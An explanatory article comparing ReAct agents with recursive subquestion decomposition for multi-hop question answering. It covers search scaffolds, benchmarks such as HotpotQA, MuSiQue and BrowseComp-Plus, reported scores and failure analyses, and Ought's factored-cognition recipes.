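# ReAct and Recursive Subquestion Decomposition in Question-Answering Agents

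## Multi-hop questions, search tools and context windows

A question-answering agent is a program that answers questions by running a language model with tools, most often a search engine. Many questions need only one search, but others need several because the facts are in different documents, and the agent may have to read one document to learn what to search for next. Two main designs handle such questions. ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, keeps a single running record of the model's reasoning, searches and search results. Recursive subquestion decomposition breaks the question into smaller ones and gives each to a separate run of the model.

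### What a model call takes in and returns

Each call to a language model takes a text input, the prompt, and returns more text. The model processes both as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and generates its output one token at a time. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call. The instructions, question, documents and output must all fit within it. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless a program copies it into the next prompt.

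Context windows have grown. In *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) used a version of GPT-3 that could read about 8,000 tokens, and they limited retrieval to 15 paragraphs per question to leave room for worked examples. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran agents that typically filled more than 200,000 tokens on hard questions. Even that is tiny beside the collections that agents search. The largest in that paper has 553 million documents, so something still has to select what the model reads.

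Models do better on problems with several steps if they write the steps out, which chain-of-thought prompting gets them to do. The original form of the prompt contains a few worked examples, each with a question, the intermediate steps and the answer, and the model follows the same pattern on a new question. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives the toy example of joining the fourth letters of the words in "Herbert Alexander Simon". The chain states that the fourth letter of Herbert is b, that of Alexander is x and that of Simon is o, and then joins the three. The model produces each step from the text so far, including the steps it has already written. Current reasoning models write such steps without any examples.

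On factual questions, a chain of thought can draw only on the prompt and what the model learned in training. If a fact is in neither, the model is likely to write a plausible but false step, and later steps then build on it.

Search tools fill the gap. A language model cannot run a search itself and can only write text that requests one, so the program around it, called the scaffold or in many papers the harness, runs the search. The scaffold puts a description of the tools into the prompt, and the model writes a request in an agreed format, with the name of a tool and a query. The scaffold extracts the request from the model's text, runs the search and adds the result, called an observation, to the prompt of the next call. In *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centric model, the model writes its requests as XML and the server converts them into the structured form that other software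 expects. *HybridResearcher* (2026) describes a typical small set of tools. One searches the collection and returns the top five documents with a snippet of each, another fetches the full text of a single document, and a third submits the final answer and ends the run.

Observations usually stay in the prompt for the rest of the run, so a scaffold that returns long documents fills the context window quickly. In the *Jais 3* tests, the scaffold deletes all earlier tool calls and their results once the prompt reaches 95,000 tokens.

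### Questions that one search cannot answer

A multi-hop question is a question whose answer requires joining facts from two or more documents. The paper on interleaved retrieval by Trivedi and colleagues gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and a search for its name finds its Wikipedia article, which does not mention the country of manufacture. The agent first has to find out that Mack Rides made it, and then search for Mack Rides to learn that the company is German. It cannot write the second search until it knows the maker, because the question does not mention Mack Rides. "Who made Lost Gravity?" is called a subquestion, a smaller question whose answer helps to answer the larger one.

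*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) includes comparison questions, such as whether the rock bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. Answering this question also requires two documents. But because the question names both bands, neither search depends on the other's result, and an agent can run them in either order or at the same time.

Yang and colleagues first gave their model ten paragraphs, including the two it needed, and then made the system find its own paragraphs among the openings of all Wikipedia articles, using the question itself as the query. On questions of the Lost Gravity type, which they call bridge questions, the F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) fell from 59 to 30. On comparison questions it fell only from 55 to 51. They attributed the difference to retrieval, since a comparison question usually names both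 of the things to look up. The model is now very old, but its scores still show how poorly a single search worded like the question works when one lookup depends on another.

Many questions are neither chains nor comparisons. In a sample of 100 HotpotQA questions, Yang and colleagues counted 42 chains, 27 comparisons and 15 questions that ask for the one thing that has several properties. Harder benchmarks include questions of this kind with more clues. One asks for a research publication from before June 2023 that covers cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations, and has three co-authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. The answer is a text on the science of bread. An agent can search for any of these clues immediately, but each matches too many documents, and the question doesn't indicate which clue to search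 first.

### Two ways to organise the work

A ReAct agent handles the Lost Gravity question in one transcript, a running record that the model rereads at every step. The model writes a thought, which is text for its own later use that has no effect outside the transcript, and then a search query. The scaffold adds the search result as an observation. This repeats until the model writes an answer. The model searches for "Mack Rides" only after the first result is in the transcript, and nobody has to plan that query in advance.

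A recursive decomposer splits a question into subquestions, such as "Who made Lost Gravity?" and "In what country is that maker based?" Each goes to a sub-call, a separate model call with its own context, which either answers directly or splits its question further. The parent call then combines the answers. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot et al.), an early version of this design, uses one prompt to write the next subquestion and a small controller program to route it to a handler, which can be another prompt, a further decomposition or an ordinary search engine. The second hop still depends on the first, because the agent must identify the maker before it can find the maker's country.

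The two designs differ in which model call chooses the next step and what text that call has in its context. In a ReAct agent, the same model chooses every step with the full record in its context, including dead ends. In a decomposer, the call that chooses the next step has a much shorter context, but that context may include answers without the evidence behind them.

### The benchmarks and how they score answers

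HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, which crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Nearly all of them need two hops at most.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions generated with templates from Wikipedia text and the Wikidata database. Each question comes with the chain of facts behind its answer. Some questions hide the intermediate step. In an example from *ConRAG* (2026), a rule turns "father of the father" into "paternal grandfather", so the wording no longer hints at the person in between.

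Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* because models can solve many supposedly multi-hop questions in older datasets through shortcuts. They created 25,000 questions of two to four hops, such as "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", by joining single-hop questions and filtering out combinations in which a later step did not really need the earlier answer. A model that can only do single hops scores 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets.

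Answers in these three sets are short, and papers usually score them with two measures. Exact match gives 1 if the model's answer is the same string as the reference answer, normally after the scoring script has dropped capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit. Precision, P, is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the words in the reference that also occur in the model's answer. Then

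F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference is "Germany" and the model answers "Federal Republic of Germany", the answer is correct but its exact match score is 0. Its precision is 1/4 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.4. The false answer "outside Germany" would get an F1 of 0.67. Averaging over many questions hides some of this distortion, but a wordy model still loses points on both measures, even when its answers are correct.

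*BrowseComp-Plus*, which Chen, Ma and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, takes 830 questions from BrowseComp, an OpenAI set of 1,266 questions about facts chosen to be hard to find on the web. It replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Live web pages change, and search companies do not disclose how they rank results, so a better score may come from the agent or from the search engine. With a fixed collection, researchers can keep the same retriever (the program that picks documents for a query) and swap the model, or keep the model and swap the retriever. A second language model grades the answers by comparing them with the reference answers, which avoids the "Federal Republic" problem.

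*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models on long texts without any searching. It asks questions whose answers can depend on nearly every line, such as which category is most common in a long list of short messages. If the answer is a number, the score is 0.75 to the power of the error, so a count that is off by one scores 0.75 and a count that is off by three scores 0.42. Most models tested scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues concede that a program could label each message in a separate call and then add up the labels, which is the simplest form of decomposition. The other half of the benchmark uses transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games, which are far harder to divide because the meaning of one line often depends on what the players said much earlier.

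### How much the model and the retriever matter

Chen and colleagues ran the same 830 questions with several models and retrievers. One retriever, BM25, is a classic keyword method that ranks documents by the query's words and gives more weight to rare ones. Another, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is a neural retriever that turns queries and documents into vectors and matches the closest ones, so it can find a relevant page that is worded differently from the query.

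| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (32B) | 0.48% | 3.86% | 10.36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.86% | 14.58% | 35.42% |
| Opus 4 | 2.42% | 15.54% | 36.14% |
| o3 | 19.52% | 49.28% | 63.49% |
| GPT-5 | 26.18% | 55.90% | 70.12% |

With BM25, GPT-5 scored 52 points higher than Search-R1, an open model trained specifically to search, partly because GPT-5 made about 23 searches per question and Search-R1 made fewer than two. Switching from BM25 to the better retriever added another 14 points for GPT-5 and more than doubled the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Opus 4. The "no search" scores should be read with some caution, because Chen and colleagues suspect that o3 and GPT-5 may have been trained on BrowseComp questions.

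Two further results from the same paper show why search matters and support searching step by step. GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions when it was given all the relevant documents, so for that model the difficulty lay almost entirely in finding them. BM25 found only 13.7% of the relevant documents in its top 1,000 results when the query was the full question. GPT-5, which wrote its own queries for BM25 and got five documents per search, found 61.7% of them in roughly 116 results per question.

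The scaffold also affects accuracy. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) kept GPT-5 and BM25 but tuned BM25 for long documents and retrieved up to 1,000 results per query. The model could page through these results with separate tools for browsing and reading. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 74.6%, slightly above GPT-5 with the neural retriever in the original setup, so at least some of the gap between the retrievers came from settings and tools.

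The leaderboard's top score has risen quickly. It is 80% in Tevatron's copy of the data, which has entries up to February 2026. On 19 March, *The Bloated Retriever Era Is Over* (2026), from the company LightOn, reported first place for GPT-5 with LightOn's own retriever, at 87.59%. The same model and retriever had scored 79.52% with the benchmark's standard search tool, and the only addition was a function for reading a whole document. In November, Vuong and colleagues reported higher scores in a paper, not as a leaderboard entry. GPT-5.4 reached 94.94% with their scaffold, and 91.45% and 84.70% with two others that searched the same index.

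The top scores on this benchmark leave little room for improvement, but the task is harder with a larger collection. With the same scaffold, GPT-5.4 got 51.29% on a related set of questions over six million Wikipedia articles. Small differences between papers also mean little, because each paper uses its own grading model. GPT-5's original BM25 answers score 55.9% in the paper by Chen and colleagues, 57.59% in the main column of the leaderboard data and 58.3% under the grader that Hsu and colleagues used. The effect of the scaffold is a more serious problem for comparing ReAct with decomposition, because a change of tools alone can move the same model's score by ten points or more. To be informative, a test of the two designs has to give both the same model, retriever and tools.

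## ReAct: thoughts, searches and results in one transcript

Before ReAct, most work used language models either to reason, as in chain-of-thought prompting, or to act, as in systems where a model chose searches or clicks without writing reasoning first. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022) combined reasoning and actions in one text. The method needed only a prompt with a few worked examples, and researchers still use it as a baseline in 2026.

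### Thoughts as an extra kind of action

Yao and colleagues start from a standard description of an agent. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ from a set A of allowed actions. The choice depends on the context cₜ, which is everything that has happened so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The agent chooses actions using its policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each action in context cₜ. For a question-answering agent, the first observation is the question, the policy is the language model, and the action set A contains searches and the final answer. A can also contain anything else the scaffold can run, such as a tool that passes a subquestion to another agent.

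An agent sometimes needs several steps of reasoning to work out the right action from its context. After three searches, for example, it may have every fact it needs but still have to combine them. If it must write its next action immediately, it has nowhere to write out that reasoning.

ReAct enlarges the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. An action from A, such as a search, goes to the outside world and brings back an observation. An action from L is a thought. It brings back no observation, so the new context is just the old one with the thought added at the end:

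cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), where âₜ is a thought from L

A thought can therefore affect the run only through what the model writes after it. If the transcript ends with "I need to find out where Mack Rides is based", the model will very likely search for Mack Rides next.

Because L is unlimited, an agent starting from scratch could hardly learn by trial and error which thoughts help. Yao and colleagues therefore used a pretrained language model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, and left its weights unchanged. For HotpotQA, they wrote full solutions to six training questions as examples, including thoughts, actions and observations. Adding more examples did not improve the results. In these examples, a thought comes before nearly every action. For longer tasks, such as a household game, the examples have only occasional thoughts, and the model decides when to write one.

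### The loop and its three tools

The scaffold runs this loop:

```
context = worked examples + question
repeat up to 7 times:
    thought, action = model(context)
    context = context + thought + action
    if action is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    observation = run(action)
    context = context + observation
return "no answer"
```

The scaffold has to stop the model as soon as the action is complete. Otherwise the model may continue and invent the observation.

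The original agent had three tools, all working on Wikipedia:

- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the page with that name. If there is no such page, it returns five similar names.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the current page that contains the string, like the "find" function in a browser.
- `finish[answer]` gives the answer and ends the run.

Yao and colleagues deliberately kept these tools weak. The search needs a query close to a page's exact title, so the model has to work out what to look for instead of relying on a good retriever.

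On the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?", a run could go like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find who manufactured Lost Gravity, then find that company's country. | search[Lost Gravity] | A steel roller coaster at Walibi Holland in the Netherlands, manufactured by Mack Rides. |
| 2 | The ride is in the Netherlands, but Mack Rides made it. I need to search Mack Rides. | search[Mack Rides] | A German company that designs and constructs amusement rides, based in Waldkirch. |
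| 3 | Mack Rides is a German company, so the answer is Germany. | finish[Germany] | None. The run ends. |

The first observation contains a tempting wrong answer, the Netherlands, and the second thought rules it out before the model searches again.

The model doesn't need `lookup` in this run, because the manufacturer's name is in the opening of the first page. One of the worked examples in the original prompt uses it to find whom the *Simpsons* character Milhouse was named after. The first sentences of the Milhouse page don't give the answer, so the next thought is to look up "named after", and the tool returns a sentence that names Richard Nixon.

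### What the model writes in its thoughts

In another worked example, the question is about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The example contains most of the common types of thought. The first thought splits the question into three steps, which are to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find the area's elevation. A later thought extracts from an observation the fact that the area is the High Plains. The search for "High Plains" then returns a page with two meanings for the name, and the next thought rewords the query as "High Plains (United States)". The last thought takes the range of 1,800 to 7,000 feet from the result and gives it as the answer. In other examples, the thoughts compare dates or rule out one of two options.

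ReAct also decomposes questions. The first thought in the Colorado example is a list of subquestions, much like what a recursive decomposer would write. But in ReAct the list is only text in the transcript. The scaffold doesn't parse it or send the subquestions to separate calls, and the model can drop or change the plan after any observation. The model works on one subquestion at a time, with all the earlier ones still in its context. The drawback is that the transcript grows with every step, so long runs eventually need compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary.

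The interleaved retrieval method of Trivedi and colleagues is similar, but it uses the model's thoughts as search queries. The model writes one sentence of a chain of thought, the scaffold searches with that sentence, and the model gets the new paragraphs before it writes the next sentence. After at most eight steps, a separate call reads the collected paragraphs and answers. ReAct keeps thoughts separate from queries, so the model can also write thoughts that would make poor queries, such as "the paragraph does not tell who Milhouse is named after". With GPT-3, the interleaved method scored 7.1 F1 points higher than a single search on HotpotQA and 13.2 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA.

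### The results with PaLM

PaLM is long out of date, but many claims about ReAct go back to this experiment. The model received the question without any supporting paragraphs. Yao and colleagues built the baselines by deleting parts of the same worked examples. "Actions only" removes the thoughts, chain of thought removes the searches and their results, and standard prompting keeps only the questions and answers. They also tested the model on FEVER, a set of claims that it has to label as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from Wikipedia.

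| Method | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, most common answer of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Sampled chains of thought, then ReAct if they disagree | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then sampled chains of thought if it gives no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |

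On HotpotQA, adding thoughts to the searches raised the score by 1.7 points, but ReAct still scored 2 points below chain of thought, which didn't use search. PaLM could answer many of these questions from memory, and the search tool was poor. Searching helped more on FEVER, where a true claim and a false one may differ in a single detail.

The best HotpotQA score, 35.1, came from running ReAct first and switching to sampled chains of thought if it had not answered within seven steps. Since the switch happens only when ReAct gives no answer, the whole gain of 7.7 points over plain ReAct comes from those questions. Most of the combined score does not depend on searching, since the sampled chains reached 33.4 by themselves. But the combination needed only three to five samples to match the score that sampled chains alone reached with 21. Specialised systems trained on HotpotQA scored 67.5, far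 above all these methods.

ReAct prompting was the worst of the four basic methods on the smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, apparently because these models could not learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 3,000 transcripts in which ReAct had reached the right answer, and ReAct became the best of the four. After this fine-tuning, the 8-billion model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion model. Fine-tuning on answers or chains of thought alone worked much less well. Yao and colleagues think this mostly teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them false, while training on ReAct transcripts teaches it how to look facts up. Later systems use reinforcement learning to train models to search.

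### How the runs failed

Yao and colleagues also labelled 200 HotpotQA answers by hand, 50 right and 50 wrong from each of ReAct and chain of thought. They found invented facts or reasoning in 56% of the wrong answers from chain of thought and in none of those from ReAct, although a sample of 50 could miss a rate of a few per cent. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's wrong answers, against 16% for chain of thought, and searches that returned nothing useful accounted for another 23% of ReAct's.

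In one of these reasoning errors, which was specific to ReAct, the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions and never got out of the loop. Yao and colleagues suspected greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Once a transcript contains a repeated step, the same step becomes likely again, and greedy decoding never picks a less likely alternative.

Other runs failed because of a bad plan. In one, the model had to find the middle name of an actress who was cast in *Hairspray* alongside nine named people. It planned in its first thought to search for all nine, and it started at the top of the list. It could not have finished within the limit of seven steps, and searching for the musical itself would have been a better start. Still, the limit rarely stopped a good run. Only 0.84% of the correct runs used all seven steps, and a higher limit did not raise the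 score.

The remaining 29% of the ReAct answers marked wrong were right but didn't match the reference. In one, the model answered "Israeli" and the reference was "Israel-American". Chain of thought had almost the same share, 28%, so these mismatches lower both scores without changing the comparison much. Some reference answers were also out of date. For example, a hotel had grown since the dataset was made, and only ReAct found its current size.

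Some right answers were also lucky. Asked whether the board game San Marco or About Time came out first, the ReAct agent searched for San Marco and found a district of Venice. It found no page for About Time, assumed it was a 2013 film, and answered San Marco, which was correct. Yao and colleagues found invented facts or reasoning behind 6% of ReAct's right answers and 14% of chain of thought's. If those shares hold for the whole test, about 26% of ReAct's answers were right without such inventions, compared with about 25% of chain of thought's, which would eliminate ReAct's 2-point deficit on HotpotQA.

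### The "brittle foundations" criticism

ReAct's largest gains in 2022 came on ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household jobs such as putting a clean knife on a countertop, rather than on question answering. The best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. In one game, the agent without thoughts tried to clean the knife before going to the sink, then repeated the same few commands until the run ended.

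Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, doubted that thoughts explained the gain. The original ALFWorld prompts contained two worked examples of the same type of job the agent had to do. Verma and colleagues changed only these examples. In one version, they moved all the thoughts to the start of the example, before the first action. In another, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, generic encouragement such as "take a deep breath" that gave no information about the task. They also took one or both examples from a different type of job. The table gives the percentage of games won.

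| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| One example from another job | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another job | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues concluded that the models mostly imitated examples that closely resembled the task, and that neither the interleaving nor the content of the thoughts was the source of ReAct's performance. The last row is strong evidence that the examples mattered a great deal, because the different jobs take place in the same house and use most of the same actions. Even small differences between the examples and the job could lower scores sharply. GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed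 how to put away one object and the job was to put away two.

The evidence about the thoughts is weaker. All three GPT models did better with all the thoughts at the start, but Claude 3 Opus, the best model in the test, did slightly worse. With placebo thoughts, Claude lost nearly half its successes. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games per version, so a 6.6-point gap amounts to four games. The dependence on similar examples was not specific to ReAct. With all the thoughts at the start, GPT-3.5 Turbo still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another job.

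It is also unclear how far the criticism applies to multi-hop questions. Verma and colleagues studied only household planning. The journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), adds an online shopping task and more models, but no question answering. Bhambri and colleagues note that moving the thoughts to the start is possible only because the house does not change during the game. For the Lost Gravity question, the agent could also start with a plan to find the maker and then its country, but not with a thought that names Mack Rides.

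More importantly, the experiment moved only the thoughts. The agent still took one action at a time and read each result before choosing the next, which is the part of ReAct that matters most for chained questions. The question-answering tests also used less tailored examples, with the same six for every HotpotQA question. The HotpotQA results do give the critics some support, since removing the thoughts lowered PaLM's score by only 1.7 points.

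### Later tests on multi-hop questions

Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents*, compared ReAct with a single search that used the question as the query. They tested two small open models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B, on 500 questions from each of three datasets. On 2WikiMultihopQA, ReAct raised F1 from 21.0 to 43.1 for Qwen and from 35.7 to 54.6 for Llama. On HotpotQA, it lowered F1 from 27.0 to 19.5 for Qwen and from 39.5 to 34.7 for Llama. On MuSiQue, both models scored 15 or less with either method.

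Qwen's poor HotpotQA result came from runs that ended early, not from bad searching. ReAct retrieved a text containing the correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, compared with 27.8% for the single search. But only 47.9% of Qwen's ReAct runs reached a `finish` action. The scaffold ended a run whenever the model broke the required format of thoughts and actions, so many runs stopped before the model could use what it had found.

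Murphy and colleagues also show how one false thought can cause errors in later steps. For a question about the paternal grandfather of Pepin of Herstal, a Frankish ruler, the agent retrieved a text saying that the grandfather was Ansegisel's father. Its next thought named Ansegisel himself, and the later steps built on that mistake. Changing how the model picks its tokens reduced such errors and kept more runs in the right format. One method, which gives more weight to what the model's later layers predict, raised Qwen's F1 on HotpotQA from 19.5 to 32.6.

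Stronger models have less trouble with the format. Liu (2026), in *Track, Rank, Crack*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with search, lookup and finish tools and a limit of 20 turns. ReAct scored 60.2 exact match on HotpotQA. This is not comparable with PaLM's 27.4, because Liu's agent searched only the ten paragraphs supplied with each question, while PaLM had to find its pages in all of Wikipedia.

The comparisons within Liu's test are more useful. Plain ReAct scored 60.2 on HotpotQA, and requiring an explicit chain of thought before every action lowered the score to 57.7. Self-Ask, a prompt that makes the model write out subquestions and answer them in order, scored 58.8, and interleaved retrieval scored 56.8. So with a strong model, requiring more reasoning or a fixed form of decomposition did not improve on plain ReAct.

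Results on other tasks are mixed on whether extra thoughts help. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) reports that a small web agent trained to write a thought before each action scored 4.0 points lower than one trained without thoughts, and took seven times as long. However, another model wrote the thoughts used in training, and for 43% of the steps it did so after seeing the correct action. On the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) found that removing the agent's scratchpad for thoughts lowered its score from 57.50% to 51.75% and reduced the cost by 32%.

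*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes several ways thinking first can make an agent perform worse. In one case, the model did a calculation in its reasoning instead of using the code tool, and got it wrong. In another, it worded its search to confirm a strong guess it already had, while the same agent without thinking sent a neutral query and found the answer at once. In a third, it concluded that an online document was inaccessible and never searched for it.

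Longer chains are still hard for ReAct. In Liu's test, its exact match on MuSiQue fell from 54.6 on two-hop questions to 52.0 on three-hop and 42.0 on four-hop questions. On the four-hop questions, 17.8% of runs used all 20 turns without answering, so even a 2026 model sometimes fails to finish, as PaLM did.

Liu then had the agent keep structured notes and rewrite them after every observation. The notes contain three lists: confirmed facts with their sources, possible answers ranked by evidence, and open questions. The agent chooses its next search based on the most important open question. With these notes, exact match on four-hop questions rose from 42.0 to 53.1. Most of the gain came from the facts with sources, which reached 49.9 without the other two lists. Free-form notes did not help, scoring 41.7.

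Part of the improvement came from a message at turn 14 telling the agent to answer from what it had. Without that message, the agent with structured notes kept checking facts it already had and ran out of turns on 24.7% of the questions. The message did not help an agent without structured notes. Liu both designed and tested the method, but the gap between structured and free-form notes is large. At least on multi-hop questions, what the model writes between searches seems to matter, contrary to what Verma and colleagues found for household tasks.

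## Recursive decomposition: a tree of subquestions

ReAct keeps all its work in one transcript, while a recursive decomposer spreads its work over a tree of model calls. The root call holds the original question, and the leaf calls answer their questions without splitting them further.

### Amplification and factored cognition

The design comes from AI safety research. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train a model on tasks too hard for a person to do or judge. A person breaks a question into subquestions, the current model answers them, and the person combines the answers into a better one than the model could give alone. The model then trains on that answer, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. The subquestions only produce training data, and the trained model answers in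 a single pass, possibly by a quite different method. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research non-profit Ought, describes the more general idea of breaking difficult thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. In its thought experiment, you have 15 minutes for a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of which can do the same.

Amplification assumes that a person can identify smaller parts of a task and can do the smallest parts, as OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains. A question-answering agent needs the same two abilities from its model. The 2018 experiments provide little evidence about the first ability, because they used five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, and a hand-written program did all the splitting.

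### The recursive recipe

Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, a programming tutorial from Ought, dropped the training and used the tree itself to answer questions, with GPT-3 making every call. In outline, the program is:

```
answer(question, depth):
    pairs = []
    if depth > 0:
        subquestions = split(question)
        for each q in subquestions, in parallel:
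            add (q, answer(q, depth - 1)) to pairs
    return model(pairs + question)
```

The recursion depth, `depth`, is how many more layers of subquestions the program may add below this call. At depth 0, the program skips to the last line and the model answers the question directly, so the call is a leaf.

At any depth above 0, `split` calls the model once to request two to five subquestions that would help answer the question, each worded to make sense without the original. `answer` then calls itself on every subquestion with the depth reduced by one, so each subquestion can have its own subquestions until the depth reaches 0. The subquestions at each level run in parallel to save time.

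The last line prompts the model to answer the question, with the subquestions and their answers placed first as background information. Each call returns only its finished answer to the call above it, so a call two layers above a leaf receives the leaf's text only if the call in between repeats it.

The tutorial's example is "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" GPT-3 split it into five subquestions: what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, what its benefits are and what its side effects are. The final answers, in shortened form, were:

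| Depth | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. |
| 1 | The evidence is mixed. Some studies found better memory and reaction time, others found no significant effect, and people may differ. |
| 2 | The evidence is inconclusive. Some studies found a benefit in healthy adults, others found no significant effect, and more research is needed. |

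The answer at depth 1 is more balanced than the one at depth 0, but it isn't clear that splitting the question caused the improvement. The subquestion "How does creatine affect cognition?" just rewords the original question. When Stuhlmüller and colleagues printed the subanswers, the answer to that one already mentioned the mixed evidence, including the memory and reaction time results and the studies that found no effect. GPT-3 apparently had this information but left it out when it answered the original wording. Depth 2 adds little. No call used a search tool, so all three answers come from what the model learned in training.

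The number of calls grows quickly with depth. If every split gives b subquestions and the depth is d, the program makes

answering calls: 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

and one splitting call for each question that is not a leaf:

splitting calls: 1 + b + … + bᵈ⁻¹

With five subquestions per split and depth 2, the tree needs 31 answering calls, 25 of them at the leaves, and 6 splitting calls, for a total of 37. Depth 1 needs 7 calls, and depth 3 needs 187. The waiting time grows much more slowly because all the calls in a layer can run at once. A tree of depth d takes d rounds of splitting and d + 1 rounds of answering, so the 37 calls take five rounds. The number of calls is only a rough guide to token use because prompts vary in length.

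Many of these calls are unnecessary. At depth 2 the program splits every subquestion, even "What is cognition?", which the model can answer directly. One of the tutorial's exercises is to let the model decide whether to answer or split a question, and later systems do this.

### When a subquestion needs another's answer

The parallel recipe fails on the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" because the splitting call has to write all the subquestions before any of them has an answer. It can write "Who made Lost Gravity?", but the subquestion about the country should name the manufacturer, Mack Rides, and no call has found that name yet.

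The model could write "In what country is that maker based?", but the sub-call that receives this question can't identify the maker. The model could fill in a maker from memory, but that would be a guess. Or it could write "In what country is the maker of Lost Gravity based?", which is self-contained but repeats the original question, with both hops still to do. More depth doesn't help, because the next split has the same problem. The root eventually receives the name Mack Rides from the other sub-call, and it can still answer correctly if the model has memorized where the company is based. But even if the leaves had a search tool, no call would search for Mack Rides.

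The parallel recipe suits comparison questions much better, such as the one about LostAlone and Guster, where a separate sub-call can count each band's members.

Two more of the tutorial's exercises address these weaknesses by asking the subquestions in sequence, so that earlier answers can shape later ones, and by giving each sub-call the questions above it in the tree. The original version of amplification already worked in sequence. One of its toy tasks is to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. For 2k shuffles, the program first asks where the item is after k shuffles, then asks where an item starting from that position ends up after another k. OpenAI's informal example of protecting a computer network splits the task into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. Doing the last part properly requires the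 results of the other two.

### Asking one subquestion at a time

Decomposed Prompting (Khot et al.) writes each subquestion only after the previous one has been answered. The subquestions come from a prompt called the decomposer, which contains worked examples of split questions. Separate handlers each do one kind of subtask, and a controller passes text between the decomposer and the handlers.

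At each step, the decomposer receives the original question and the record so far, which is a list of triples

(f₁, Q₁, A₁), …, (fₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ)

where Qᵢ is a subquestion, fᵢ is the handler that received it and Aᵢ is the answer that came back. The decomposer writes the next subquestion and the name of a handler. The controller sends the subquestion there and adds the answer to the record. When the decomposer writes an end marker instead of another subquestion, the controller returns the last answer.

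For the Lost Gravity question, the record looks like this:

| Step | Subquestion | Handler | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which company manufactured Lost Gravity? | Search and read | Mack Rides, with the titles of the pages found |
| 2 | The company Mack Rides is from which country? | Search and read | Germany, with the titles of the pages found |
| 3 | The original question, with the paragraphs from both searches | Read | Germany |

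The subquestion in step 2 contains the name from step 1, so it stands alone and a search for it finds the right page. The search-and-read handler is itself a small decomposer that sends the subquestion to a search engine and then passes the results to a model prompt that extracts the answer. Step 3 answers the original question using the evidence from both searches, not only the two short subanswers.

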